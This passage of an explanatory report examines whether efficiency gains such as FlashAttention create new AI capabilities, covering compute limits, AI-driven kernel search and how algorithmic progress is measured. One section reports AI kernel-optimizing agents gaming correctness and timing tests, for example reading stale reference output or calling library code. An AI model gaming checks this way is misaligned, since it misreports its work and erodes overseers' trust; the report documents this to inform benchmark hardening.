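Even with an unlimited budget, a training run can only be so large if it has to finish in a fixed time. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled three-month runs on the hardware of the time. They estimated that utilization would start to fall above about 10²⁸ FLOPs, roughly 1,500 times the compute used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Above about 10³¹ FLOPs, they estimated that no number of GPUs could finish in time, because each layer has to wait for the one before it and each batch has to wait for the previous update. They also estimated that better connections between chips could raise these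 limits by at most a factor of 100, and that going further would require different algorithms, such as ones that allow much larger batches.

Buying more GPUs is a weaker substitute for efficiency when the limit is the memory of one device, because programmers have to divide the work and move data between GPUs. At 65,536 tokens, the layer from the earlier test would need about 109 GPUs with 40 gigabytes each with standard attention, but only a third of one GPU's memory with FlashAttention. Doubling the length would quadruple the number of GPUs needed for standard attention.

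Delay is even harder to reduce by spending more. Suppose a response takes 100 milliseconds, of which 30 go to steps that have to run in order and can't be divided among chips. However many chips are added, the response will still take at least 30 milliseconds. Distilling a video model so that it needs fewer denoising steps shortens this sequential part. For language models, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes a trade-off between the cost per token and the speed at which one response appears. A company can pay for faster responses, but memory speed, network speed and the delay in each exchange between chips limit how much faster they get.

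Research also has steps that have to happen in order. With ten times as many computers, Alex Krizhevsky could have tested ten versions of AlexNet at once. But if each design depended on the previous result, he would still have had to wait six days for each result. Faster training shortens that wait.

### Speedups that nothing followed

These eight cases are a biased sample. People remember them because something important came afterwards, so they can't show how often a speedup leads to a new ability. Estimating that would require a list of all the speedups from some period, including the forgotten ones.

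Many approximate attention methods reduced the arithmetic so that it grew roughly in proportion to text length. But Dao and colleagues point out that many were no faster than standard attention in practice and never came into wide use. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that reporting only FLOPs or only parameter count can make a model look more efficient than it is. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) found that neural-network operations with equal FLOPs did not always take equal time.

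Linformer, which approximates attention, was 2.5 times as fast as standard attention on a set of tests with 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, slightly ahead of FlashAttention at 2.4 times. It also used little enough memory to process 65,536 tokens on a 40-gigabyte GPU. Yet it did no better than guessing on Path-X. The two Path-X results come from different studies with different training procedures, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that speed and low memory use were not enough. The approximation may have discarded information that the task required.

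Other speedups shrank when researchers tested them more carefully. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for faster training with ordinary training, using fixed budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. One method, layer stacking, starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make a deeper one. On a test of following instructions, it scored 38.9 with the 6-hour budget, compared with 34.2 for ordinary training. With the 24-hour budget it still scored 38.9, while ordinary training reached 39.5. None of the six methods improved performance on the final tasks with the 24-hour budget.

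Kaddour and colleagues trace some of the earlier claims to an unfair comparison. Updates to a model usually get smaller towards the end of a training run, and the model reaches its best quality only when that schedule is complete. If researchers stop the ordinary run when the faster method finishes, the ordinary model is still partway through its schedule and looks worse than it should.

Poor tuning can have a similar effect. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual rule for updating a language model's parameters. Earlier work had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. With every method carefully tuned, the best speedup was 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Changing one setting in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed,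 a gain as large as those claimed for many of the new methods. On the curve with an exponent of 0.05, a 1.1-fold gain reduces the loss by about 0.5%.

Small speedups can also matter in combination. Ten separate 1.1-fold improvements multiply to a 2.6-fold improvement if they don't overlap. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) combines a loss curve with efficiency that improves every year. In Lu's formula, with a constant yearly budget and no efficiency gains, the part of the loss above its minimum falls by 14% over ten years. It falls by 25% if efficiency doubles every two years. A new ability that appears during that time may depend partly on dozens of improvements, none of which would have been enough alone.

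## Whether optimizations found by AI could unlock capabilities

Since 2025, several companies have used language models to search for faster versions of the programs that train and run neural networks. Most of the results make a single operation faster, by between a few percent and a few times. Such gains save money, and enough of them could pay for a larger model. It is less clear whether this kind of search could find an optimization like FlashAttention, which let transformers work on inputs that had been too long for them.

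### How an automated search works

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known systems of this kind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the search runs in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that can score any version.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
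3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluation function runs the new version and scores it.
5. The system stores promising versions in the database and returns to step 2.

A GPU kernel is usually scored on its speed, and the score counts only if the kernel's output matches that of a trusted reference program. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a search in which AI agents can edit the kernel but not the tests, the data or the reference program.

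Keeping only the fastest version can trap a search, because a better design may start out slower. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of the best kernel from one search by Amazon through 270 steps. Over those steps, the kernel's speed rose from 6 to 27 times the baseline, but 76 of them brought no improvement or made the kernel slower.

NVIDIA's *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more control than AlphaEvolve, in which fixed rules decide which earlier versions the model sees and when to test a new one. AVO lets a coding agent make those decisions, read the chip's documentation and measure where a kernel loses time. A second process steps in when the agent gets stuck.

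### What the searches have found

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks in a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's language model. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than it did with the rule Google's engineers had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. A 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so this kernel must have taken up only around 5% of the total training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

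The search took days, while engineers had needed months for such work. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup in a FlashAttention kernel used to run a finished model. In a third search, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres.

Chen and colleagues chose a harder target, the forward pass of attention on NVIDIA's B200. Experts had already spent months on two implementations, FlashAttention-4 and NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Over seven days, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions of the kernel. The fastest reached 1,668 trillion operations per second. With the mask that hides later tokens, the final kernel was 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4 to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. Without the mask, it beat cuDNN by about 2% on long texts and roughly matched it on shorter ones.

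The largest single improvement that Chen and colleagues analysed came from changing the correction that FlashAttention makes when a new block contains a higher score. An earlier version of the kernel checked whether each correction was necessary and skipped it if not. The agent removed the check, so the kernel always multiplies by a correction factor, which is 1 when nothing needs to change. This adds some arithmetic, but groups of threads no longer have to wait for one another at the check. Speed rose by 8.1% without the mask and 1.6% with it.

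These gains would do little to speed up training. Stashuk and colleagues note that the backward pass needs five matrix multiplications for every two in the forward pass. If both passes perform multiplications at the same rate, the forward pass takes two sevenths of the time, so making it 10.5% faster cuts the time training spends on attention by less than 3%.

Human guidance can still make a large difference. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) first built an autonomous agent with many specialised tools and asked it to match the speed of FlashAttention-3. After 62 hours of work by the model, it was stuck at half that speed. A simpler agent reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same task when a person occasionally asked it short questions, such as whether a limit it had reported came from the hardware or from its own design. The final kernels averaged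 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times that of FlashAttention-4.

Amazon's search covered far more operations. Amazon ran more than a thousand agents at once on SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 real models. By November 2026 its kernels led three of the benchmark's public rankings. On the 209 problems in those rankings, they averaged 4.40 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline, which is optimized code in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Most were between 2 and 10 times as fast as the baseline, though one was 1,062 times as fast and two were slower.

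### Why a faster kernel may not mean a faster model

A kernel's speedup depends on the code it is compared with. Qu and colleagues also timed their kernels against torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer, and found them 11.2 times as fast on average. In timings by NVIDIA's site, the same kernels were only 4.47 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. Most of the difference arose because torch.compile produced code that took about 2.1 times as long to run as the baseline. The rest came from Amazon's own GPUs, which ran at a higher clock speed.

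Work on KernelBench, another widely used set of problems, often uses a weak baseline. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), for example, measures speedups against PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one by one without merging them.

KernelBench has 100 single operations, 100 combinations of operations and 50 complete model architectures. Speedups tend to shrink as the task gets closer to a whole model. Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *KernelOPT*, report these averages for the problems that their system sped up by more than 3%:

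| Level | Problems that sped up | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 36 | 2.54 times |
| Combinations | 23 | 1.84 times |
| Complete architectures | 11 | 1.37 times |

Putting fast parts together can also produce wrong results. *FastKernels* (2026) tested four agents whose kernels averaged 1.6 to 6.6 times the speed of production code. At the highest level of the benchmark, where each problem contains smaller components, 71 of their kernels were both correct and faster than the production versions. When agents had also written the components, 26 of the 71 gave wrong results. One image-processing module went from 30.3 times the speed of the production version to 7.2 times when combined with agent-written components. Having the agents write the components first and then build on them produced 80 kernels that were both correct and faster than the production versions, instead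 of 45.

Time spent outside the kernel can also distort the results. Before a GPU runs a kernel, the computer has to prepare the inputs and send the command. If this takes 10 microseconds and the kernel takes another 10, halving the preparation time makes the whole operation 1.33 times as fast without changing the kernel. In a full model, the saving may disappear because the computer can often prepare one kernel while the GPU runs another.

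Much of the 1.46-fold gain over FlashAttention-4 must come from inputs on which FlashAttention-4 runs well below its best speed, or from work outside the kernel, because even a kernel that used the arithmetic units perfectly would be only 1.4 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 at its best. Oliaro and colleagues measured only a 1.10-fold gain on input sizes taken from production models.

### Kernels that pass the test without doing the work

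In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside researchers could not reproduce the speedups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the test program used memory, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI later released a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.

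A search that rewards measured speed will favour any flaw in the measurement. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several ways in which models have exploited such flaws:

- The kernel does nothing, but the test reads its answer from memory that still holds the reference program's correct output.
- The kernel runs on one queue of GPU commands while the test times another, so the work seems to finish almost at once.
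- The model writes a new kernel but never calls it, and uses an existing library function instead.

The lab found new exploits after it had fixed the old ones. On SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's researchers rejected 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for this kind of behaviour.

Qu and colleagues also caught their agents exploiting the tests and added new checks during the run. They tested kernels on input sizes and extreme values that the benchmark didn't include. One kernel was 1.62 times as fast as the baseline and passed on every required size, but some extreme inputs exceeded the range of 16-bit numbers. They replaced it with a reliable kernel that ran at about half the baseline's speed. People can't easily check the final kernels by reading them, because their median length is about 7,000 lines.

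Undetected errors would be especially harmful in training. A faulty kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing, so a long run could continue for weeks before anyone noticed that the model was learning badly.

### How much faster attention can get

The B200's rated speed for 16-bit numbers is about 2,250 trillion operations per second, a figure that Zadouri and colleagues use. AVO's fastest kernel reaches 74% of that, so the most that any further optimization of the same calculation could gain on this chip is:

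2,250 / 1,668 ≈ 1.35

Attention time grows with the square of text length, so the 1.35-fold speedup from a perfect kernel would extend a context window by at most 16% in the same running time (√1.35 ≈ 1.16).

The real limit is probably lower, because a chip may be unable to sustain its rated clock speed under a heavy load. Stashuk and colleagues found that the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles while their B200 kernel processed texts of 8,192 tokens. At the same clock speed, removing all the idle cycles would make the kernel only 3.7% faster, enough to process texts less than 2% longer in the same time.

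The original FlashAttention had far more room to improve on earlier attention code. It made attention 5.7 times as fast in its main test and removed the quadratic memory requirement. Searching for a faster version of the same kernel can't produce that memory saving again.

### Where larger gains could lie

**Operations that few people have tuned**

Chen and colleagues also ran AVO for a week on Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention design that Olmo Hybrid uses. In the most favourable case, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, AVO's kernel took 0.435 milliseconds, while an expert-written library took 1.785, a 4.1-fold speedup. NVIDIA already had its own library for a type of attention used to predict protein structures, and there AVO cut the running time by only about 5%.

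How much a faster operation speeds up a whole model depends on the operation's share of the running time. If Gated DeltaNet accounted for 10% of a model's running time, making it 4.1 times as fast would shorten the total by less than 8%.

SOL-ExecBench estimates how fast a perfect kernel would run on each problem, which allows a rough calculation of how much room remains. The speedups in this table are relative to the benchmark's baseline:

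| Type of operation | Amazon's kernels | Estimated hardware limit | Gain still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.0 times | about 10 times | about 2.5 times |
| Several operations merged into one kernel | 3.6 times | about 10 times | about 2.8 times |
| Operations on low-precision numbers | 9.2 times | about 38 times | about 4.1 times |

These operations have more room for improvement than attention does, but real kernels may never reach the estimated limits. Progress also slowed sharply during Amazon's search, with between 73 and 85% of the improvement in the benchmark score coming in the first 15% of the running time.

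Each new generation of chips needs new code to run at full speed. On the H100, for example, FlashAttention-3 was about twice as fast as FlashAttention-2. An AI system that wrote such code in a week instead of several months would give developers the full speed of a new chip earlier. It wouldn't raise the chip's maximum speed, and human engineers would probably have reached the same speed later.

**Architectures that ran slowly.** In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were an example, since they succeeded only when hardware suited to backpropagation became available, decades after the algorithm was developed.

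The same thing can happen to a new design that lacks good kernels. Suppose it needs half as many operations as a transformer to reach the same quality, but its untuned code runs at a quarter of the transformer's utilization. Training would take twice as long as for the transformer, and researchers might reasonably abandon the design. If an AI system could match the transformer's utilization within a few days, training would take half as long instead. Recurrent networks may have been such a case, because they needed a new parallel method and new GPU programs before ParaRNN could train them at 7 billion parameters.

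**Different algorithms.** The largest gains might come from algorithms whose memory use grows more slowly with input size, or that need fewer sequential steps. AI systems have already found algorithms whose work grows more slowly with problem size. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 required by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. A program can treat a large matrix as a 4 by 4 grid of smaller ones and apply the method again at each level. The number of multiplications for n by n matrices then grows as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this would save about 13% of the multiplications.

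This result is unlikely to speed up language models. They use real numbers, and one complex multiplication normally takes at least three real ones. Such methods also need extra additions and data movement, which can cancel the saving on a GPU.

### Could a search find the next FlashAttention?

The first argument against this is that hardware limits how fast code can run. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that optimizing code for one setup might make it 20 times as fast as a careless first version. He thinks that once engineers have spent some months finding the easiest improvements, perhaps a factor of 3 remains. New chips and larger clusters keep creating more of this work, but much of it only restores the utilization that developers had before. AI might do the work faster without making the final code any faster.

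A second limitation is how these searches judge correctness. A kernel has to reproduce the output of a reference program, apart from small rounding differences. FlashAttention would pass that test, but the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and distilled video models would fail because they compute different functions from the models that preceded them. To find innovations that change the function, a search has to train a model for each idea and measure the model's quality.

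AlphaEvolve can in principle search for optimizations that unlock capabilities, since a user can write an evaluation function that trains a model. Novikov and colleagues consider it practical to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. If those are GPU-hours, DeepSeek-V3's main training stage took about 27,000 times as many. Small tests can also be misleading, because the size of an improvement can change with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it, while the advantage of new optimizers over AdamW shrank, so a small test would have overstated it.

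People who expect more from AI-found optimizations often argue that the gains build on each other. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that smarter systems will design better kernels, which will make their successors faster and cheaper to train. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose changes, has already done this on a small scale by speeding up the training of models in the same family. A hundred separate savings of 1% would reduce training time by 63%, equivalent to 2.7 times as much compute. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, that increase would lower the loss by about 5%, which could matter for a task that a model can almost do.

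A search might also find a large saving that experts have missed, as they long missed the one Rabe and Staats found in attention's memory use. In principle, a search could have found that saving if it had started from standard attention and rewarded kernels for handling longer texts on the same GPU. It would have needed a suitable goal as well as a good model. AVO's tests, for example, used texts of at most 32,768 tokens and scored only correctness and speed, so halving a kernel's memory use would not in itself have raised its score.

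Small speedups can be enough for tasks with a time limit. GameNGen would need a 1.2-fold speedup to reach 24 frames per second. Poddar and colleagues report a larger average speedup, 1.37-fold, for the complete architectures their system managed to speed up, though the gain would be smaller for code that experts had already tuned.

So far, there seems to be no documented case of an optimization found by AI leading to a new model capability. The published results are savings. Google trained Gemini in 1% less time, and Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models. AVO's attention kernels compute the same function as FlashAttention-4 somewhat faster.

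The lack of examples is weak evidence that such cases are impossible or have not happened, because these projects tested speed and correctness, not what models could do with the time saved. An indirect effect would also be hard to detect. If Google used the 1% saving to train the next Gemini slightly longer, nobody could tell which of its abilities, if any, depended on the extra training. The evidence would be much clearer if a neglected architecture became competitive after an AI system rewrote its kernels, because researchers could train it with the old and new code for the same number of hours and compare the results.

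## Whether these cases blur the line between efficiency and capability

Four sources classify FlashAttention differently. Dao and colleagues, who created it, credit it with new capabilities. Sanderson and colleagues class it as a "compute-independent" advance, meaning it makes training more efficient at any scale. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists it among optimizations whose gains are limited. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out of their estimates because it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

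The four groups of authors disagree less than it seems, because they asked different questions. Dao and colleagues asked what a transformer could do with longer inputs. Sanderson and colleagues asked whether restricting chips can stop AI progress, so they looked for innovations that still help developers with few chips. Byrnes asked whether efficiency can keep growing exponentially, and Gundlach and colleagues measured the arithmetic used in training.

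Whether FlashAttention seems to matter can also depend on the unit of measurement. Sanderson and colleagues trained two small versions of GPT-2, each with and without it. Measured in operations, there was almost no gain. The compute-equivalent gain was 1.06 for the model with about 50 million parameters and 1.00 for the one with about 110 million. But training time fell from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one.

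### Treating every gain as extra compute

One view is that efficiency and capability are not deeply different, because a gain in one can be described as a gain in the other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a graph in which the same shift of the curve can count as greater efficiency or greater capability.

Researchers often multiply the compute a developer uses by the efficiency gain and call the result "effective compute". *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early estimate of its growth. The largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and algorithms had become about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million times.

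Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, uses the term "compute multipliers" in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The term includes ways of running the same model more efficiently on a chip, so FlashAttention would count. In his illustration, a twofold multiplier lets a developer solve 40% of a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a developer who kept spending $10 million would go from 40% to about 46%.

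This conversion fails when no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. Suppose an old method's loss approaches 2.5 but never reaches it, and the part above 2.5 shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is the training compute. Going from a loss of 2.6 to 2.51 takes 10 billion times as much compute, and a loss of 2.49 is impossible. If a new method can reach 2.49, its compute-equivalent gain at that level is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues informally describe such cases as requiring "infinite" compute. A similar problem arises when a text is too long for a model's context window.

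Hernandez and Brown recognized a milder version of the difficulty. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, but they did not count any efficiency gain from AlexNet, which reached an accuracy no earlier system had. They argued that a much larger efficiency gain often goes uncounted when a capability first appears. For example, scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, to match AlphaGo at the board game Go might have taken more than 1,000 times as much compute. But they warned that such comparisons can yield an "astronomical number" with little meaning, and recommended looking at the whole curve instead.

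Amodei treats reinforcement learning on chains of thought as a change of paradigm rather than a multiplier, because developers began to scale up a different kind of training. But it can also be described as a multiplier, since Epoch AI's researchers later estimated that reasoning training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

Byrnes points out that calculations of effective compute can also count the same gain twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and the new connections between them lower utilization from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. The company can now do twice as much useful computation as before. If it counts the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies that by the doubling in chips, it will claim a threefold increase.

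### The same model, computed faster

Others would say that efficiency and capability remain distinct, at least for exact optimizations such as FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues report that GPT-2 reached the same perplexity with their code as with older versions because they had not changed the model's definition. Their code saved time, but perplexity improved only when they also lengthened the context window, so the improvement came from the longer context.

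"FlashAttention: Fast and Memory-Efficient Exact Attention with IO-Awareness" attributes its Path-X result "solely" to "using a longer sequence length". This explanation omits the earlier training on smaller images, but it supports the distinction between efficiency and capability. FlashAttention made long inputs practical, and training on those inputs gave the model its ability.

Lu offers a general version of this argument. He separates "logical compute", the work that an ordinary dense model would require at uniform precision, from the time and power needed to carry it out:

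energy used = logical compute / efficiency

If a training run requires 10²⁴ logical operations and the hardware and software deliver 10¹² per joule, it uses 10¹² joules, or about 280 megawatt-hours. Doubling the efficiency halves the energy, but the model's loss stays the same. Lu warns against counting better kernels or lower precision as additional compute. The baseline would then change with every improvement, and it would be hard to tell real efficiency gains from changes in how compute is counted.

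If this view is right, a developer who installs FlashAttention and changes nothing else should get the same model sooner, with no new abilities.

The view works less well when the saving changes the model. Lu classifies sparse routing as an efficiency gain, but a mixture-of-experts model computes a different function from a dense one. In some experiments, adding experts improved memorization much more than reasoning. Two models can therefore have similar losses but different abilities, so loss alone is not enough to separate efficiency gains from capability gains.

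How much credit FlashAttention deserves for the ability depends partly on the researchers' budget. If they could not have afforded the longer inputs without it, then both the faster code and the longer inputs were necessary.

### One innovation, different budgets

On a third view, the same innovation can be a saving for one developer and a new ability for another. Pilz and colleagues provide the clearest model of this, in a paper that first appeared in 2023 and that AAAI, an AI conference, published in 2025. They write performance, p, as a function of the money invested, i:

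p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into operations and depends on hardware prices. The function f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the algorithm. Improving either function lets more people reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives each investor more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a smaller company and an individual that all want a model with a particular capability. The numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows their example. Training such a model costs $100 million at first, and the cost then falls tenfold three times.

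| Cost of the capability | Large company, $20 million | Smaller company, $2 million | Individual, $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| $10 million | New ability | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| $1 million | Saving | New ability | Out of reach |
| $100,000 | Saving | Saving | New ability |

All three price cuts are the same size, but each gives a new ability to a different developer. By the time the individual can afford the model, the large company can spend 200 times its price and may have found further capabilities that the individual still can't afford.

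GPT-2 is a real example of the access effect. Byrnes cites an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training it cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Many hobbyists who couldn't have afforded to train such a model in 2019 now can, but a large laboratory gains no new capability.

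Byrnes roughly attributes this 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware (6x), better learning algorithms (5x), optimizations (2.5x) and better data (8x). The optimizations alone would have lowered the price only to about $17,000, still too much for most hobbyists. Whether they brought the price within a particular person's budget depends on which other savings had already happened.

The model by Pilz and colleagues assumes that budgets stay fixed, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and people can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, large companies have raised their budgets quickly and keep some methods secret. Individuals can also pay to use a company's model, or download one, long before they could afford to train it. They may therefore gain a new ability because a company released a model, rather than because of an efficiency gain.

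The obvious objection is that this makes capability depend on a person's wealth. For someone asking whether any AI system can do a task, the largest budgets matter more than a hobbyist's, since the biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first. Amodei adds that companies spend their savings on more capable models instead of cutting their budgets, so at the frontier the performance effect matters more than the access effect.

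### Three tests and where they disagree

Each view suggests a test that can be applied to the eight innovations:

- **Same output:** does the new method give the same results as the old one, apart from rounding?
- **Unlimited resources:** could people have achieved the ability without the innovation if they had unlimited chips, money and time?
- **Fixed budget:** did the ability appear within a limit that the old method could not meet?

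A "yes" on either of the first two tests suggests an efficiency gain, and a "yes" on the third suggests a new capability.

| Innovation and what followed | Same output | Unlimited resources | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU training: AlexNet | Yes | Yes | Probably, for one student in about a year |
| Transformer: large language models | No | Probably | Yes |
| Fewer bits: a 26-billion-parameter model on a laptop | Nearly | Yes | Yes, in 48 gigabytes |
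| Mixture of experts: DeepSeek-V3 | No | Yes | Probably, on 2,048 GPUs in two months |
| FlashAttention: beating chance on Path-X | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Longer context: learning from a book in the prompt | Depends on the method | Yes | Yes |
| Cheaper inference: long reasoning | Depends on the method | Yes | Only for smaller budgets |
| Fast video: worlds that respond live | No | Depends on whether a deadline applies | Yes, at 24 frames per second |

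Much of the dispute over FlashAttention arises because the tests in the table give different results. It is an efficiency gain by the first two tests and probably a new capability by the third, although 61.4% accuracy on a yes-or-no task is hardly useful.

The same-output test is not enough, because a change in a model's function doesn't have to produce a new kind of ability. Mixture-of-experts models compute a different function from dense models, but Meta reached roughly the same general level of ability with a dense one. In fast video generation, distillation slightly lowers the picture quality, but the world responds to the player in time because generation is faster, not because the output changed.

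The unlimited-resources test has the opposite weakness, because almost everything passes it. With enough time, a program could solve many problems by trying every possible answer. The result also depends on how someone describes the ability. A slow video model passes if the player will wait for each frame, but it may fail if the task requires real-time responses.

The fixed-budget test comes closest to what people usually mean by a new capability, but it is easy to abuse. Suppose a job takes 10 days and a new program finishes it in 9.1. Anyone who sets the limit at 9.5 days can say the program made the job possible. So the limit has to be one a real developer or user faces, such as their laptop's memory, the length of a research grant or the frame rate a player needs.

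With that condition, the fixed-budget test is the most useful of the three for judging what happened, and the same-output test helps explain why it happened. If the outputs are identical, any new ability must come from a longer input, a larger model, more attempts or a faster response.

### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

The choice of comparison matters even more when researchers measure progress over several years. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with dense transformers.

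Suppose the first model is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM and twice as efficient as a dense transformer:

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 163 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 266 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 1,151 times | 2 times |

Both columns describe the same models. If developers stopped increasing training compute, the gain over the LSTM would stop rising. A reader who took 63% as the rate at which researchers discover better algorithms would wrongly expect the gain to keep rising.

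The figure of zero is also uncertain, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOPs and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain increased with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if either study is right about the trend, the last column should rise as well. Epoch AI raises the broader concern that the pattern found in small experiments may change at larger scales.

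Apparent progress also depends on a developer's budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for training runs of the size common in 2023. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, roughly a millionth of that size, the gain may have been only about 20 times. A university group and a large company could therefore adopt the same published methods and get very different benefits.

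### Judging a reported speedup

A claim that a new method is three times as fast can mean different things, depending on whether the researchers timed one kernel or a full training run, and what they compared it with.

It also matters whether the method brings a computation under a limit that somebody actually faces. If the computation already fits, the speedup matters mainly through how developers use the savings, and the effect is often modest. In Amodei's illustration, ten times the spending adds 20 percentage points, so a 1.5-fold saving across the whole training budget would add about 3.5 points and a threefold saving about 9.5.

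Multiplying reported gains usually overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains for the changes between an LSTM and a modern transformer, they got 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33.

A method can also matter in ways that training compute doesn't measure. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that multi-query attention, one of the methods that shrink the KV cache, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 in training. But in Noam Shazeer's original tests, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Multi-query attention later helped make long context windows practical, yet it would have been dismissed if judged by training compute alone.
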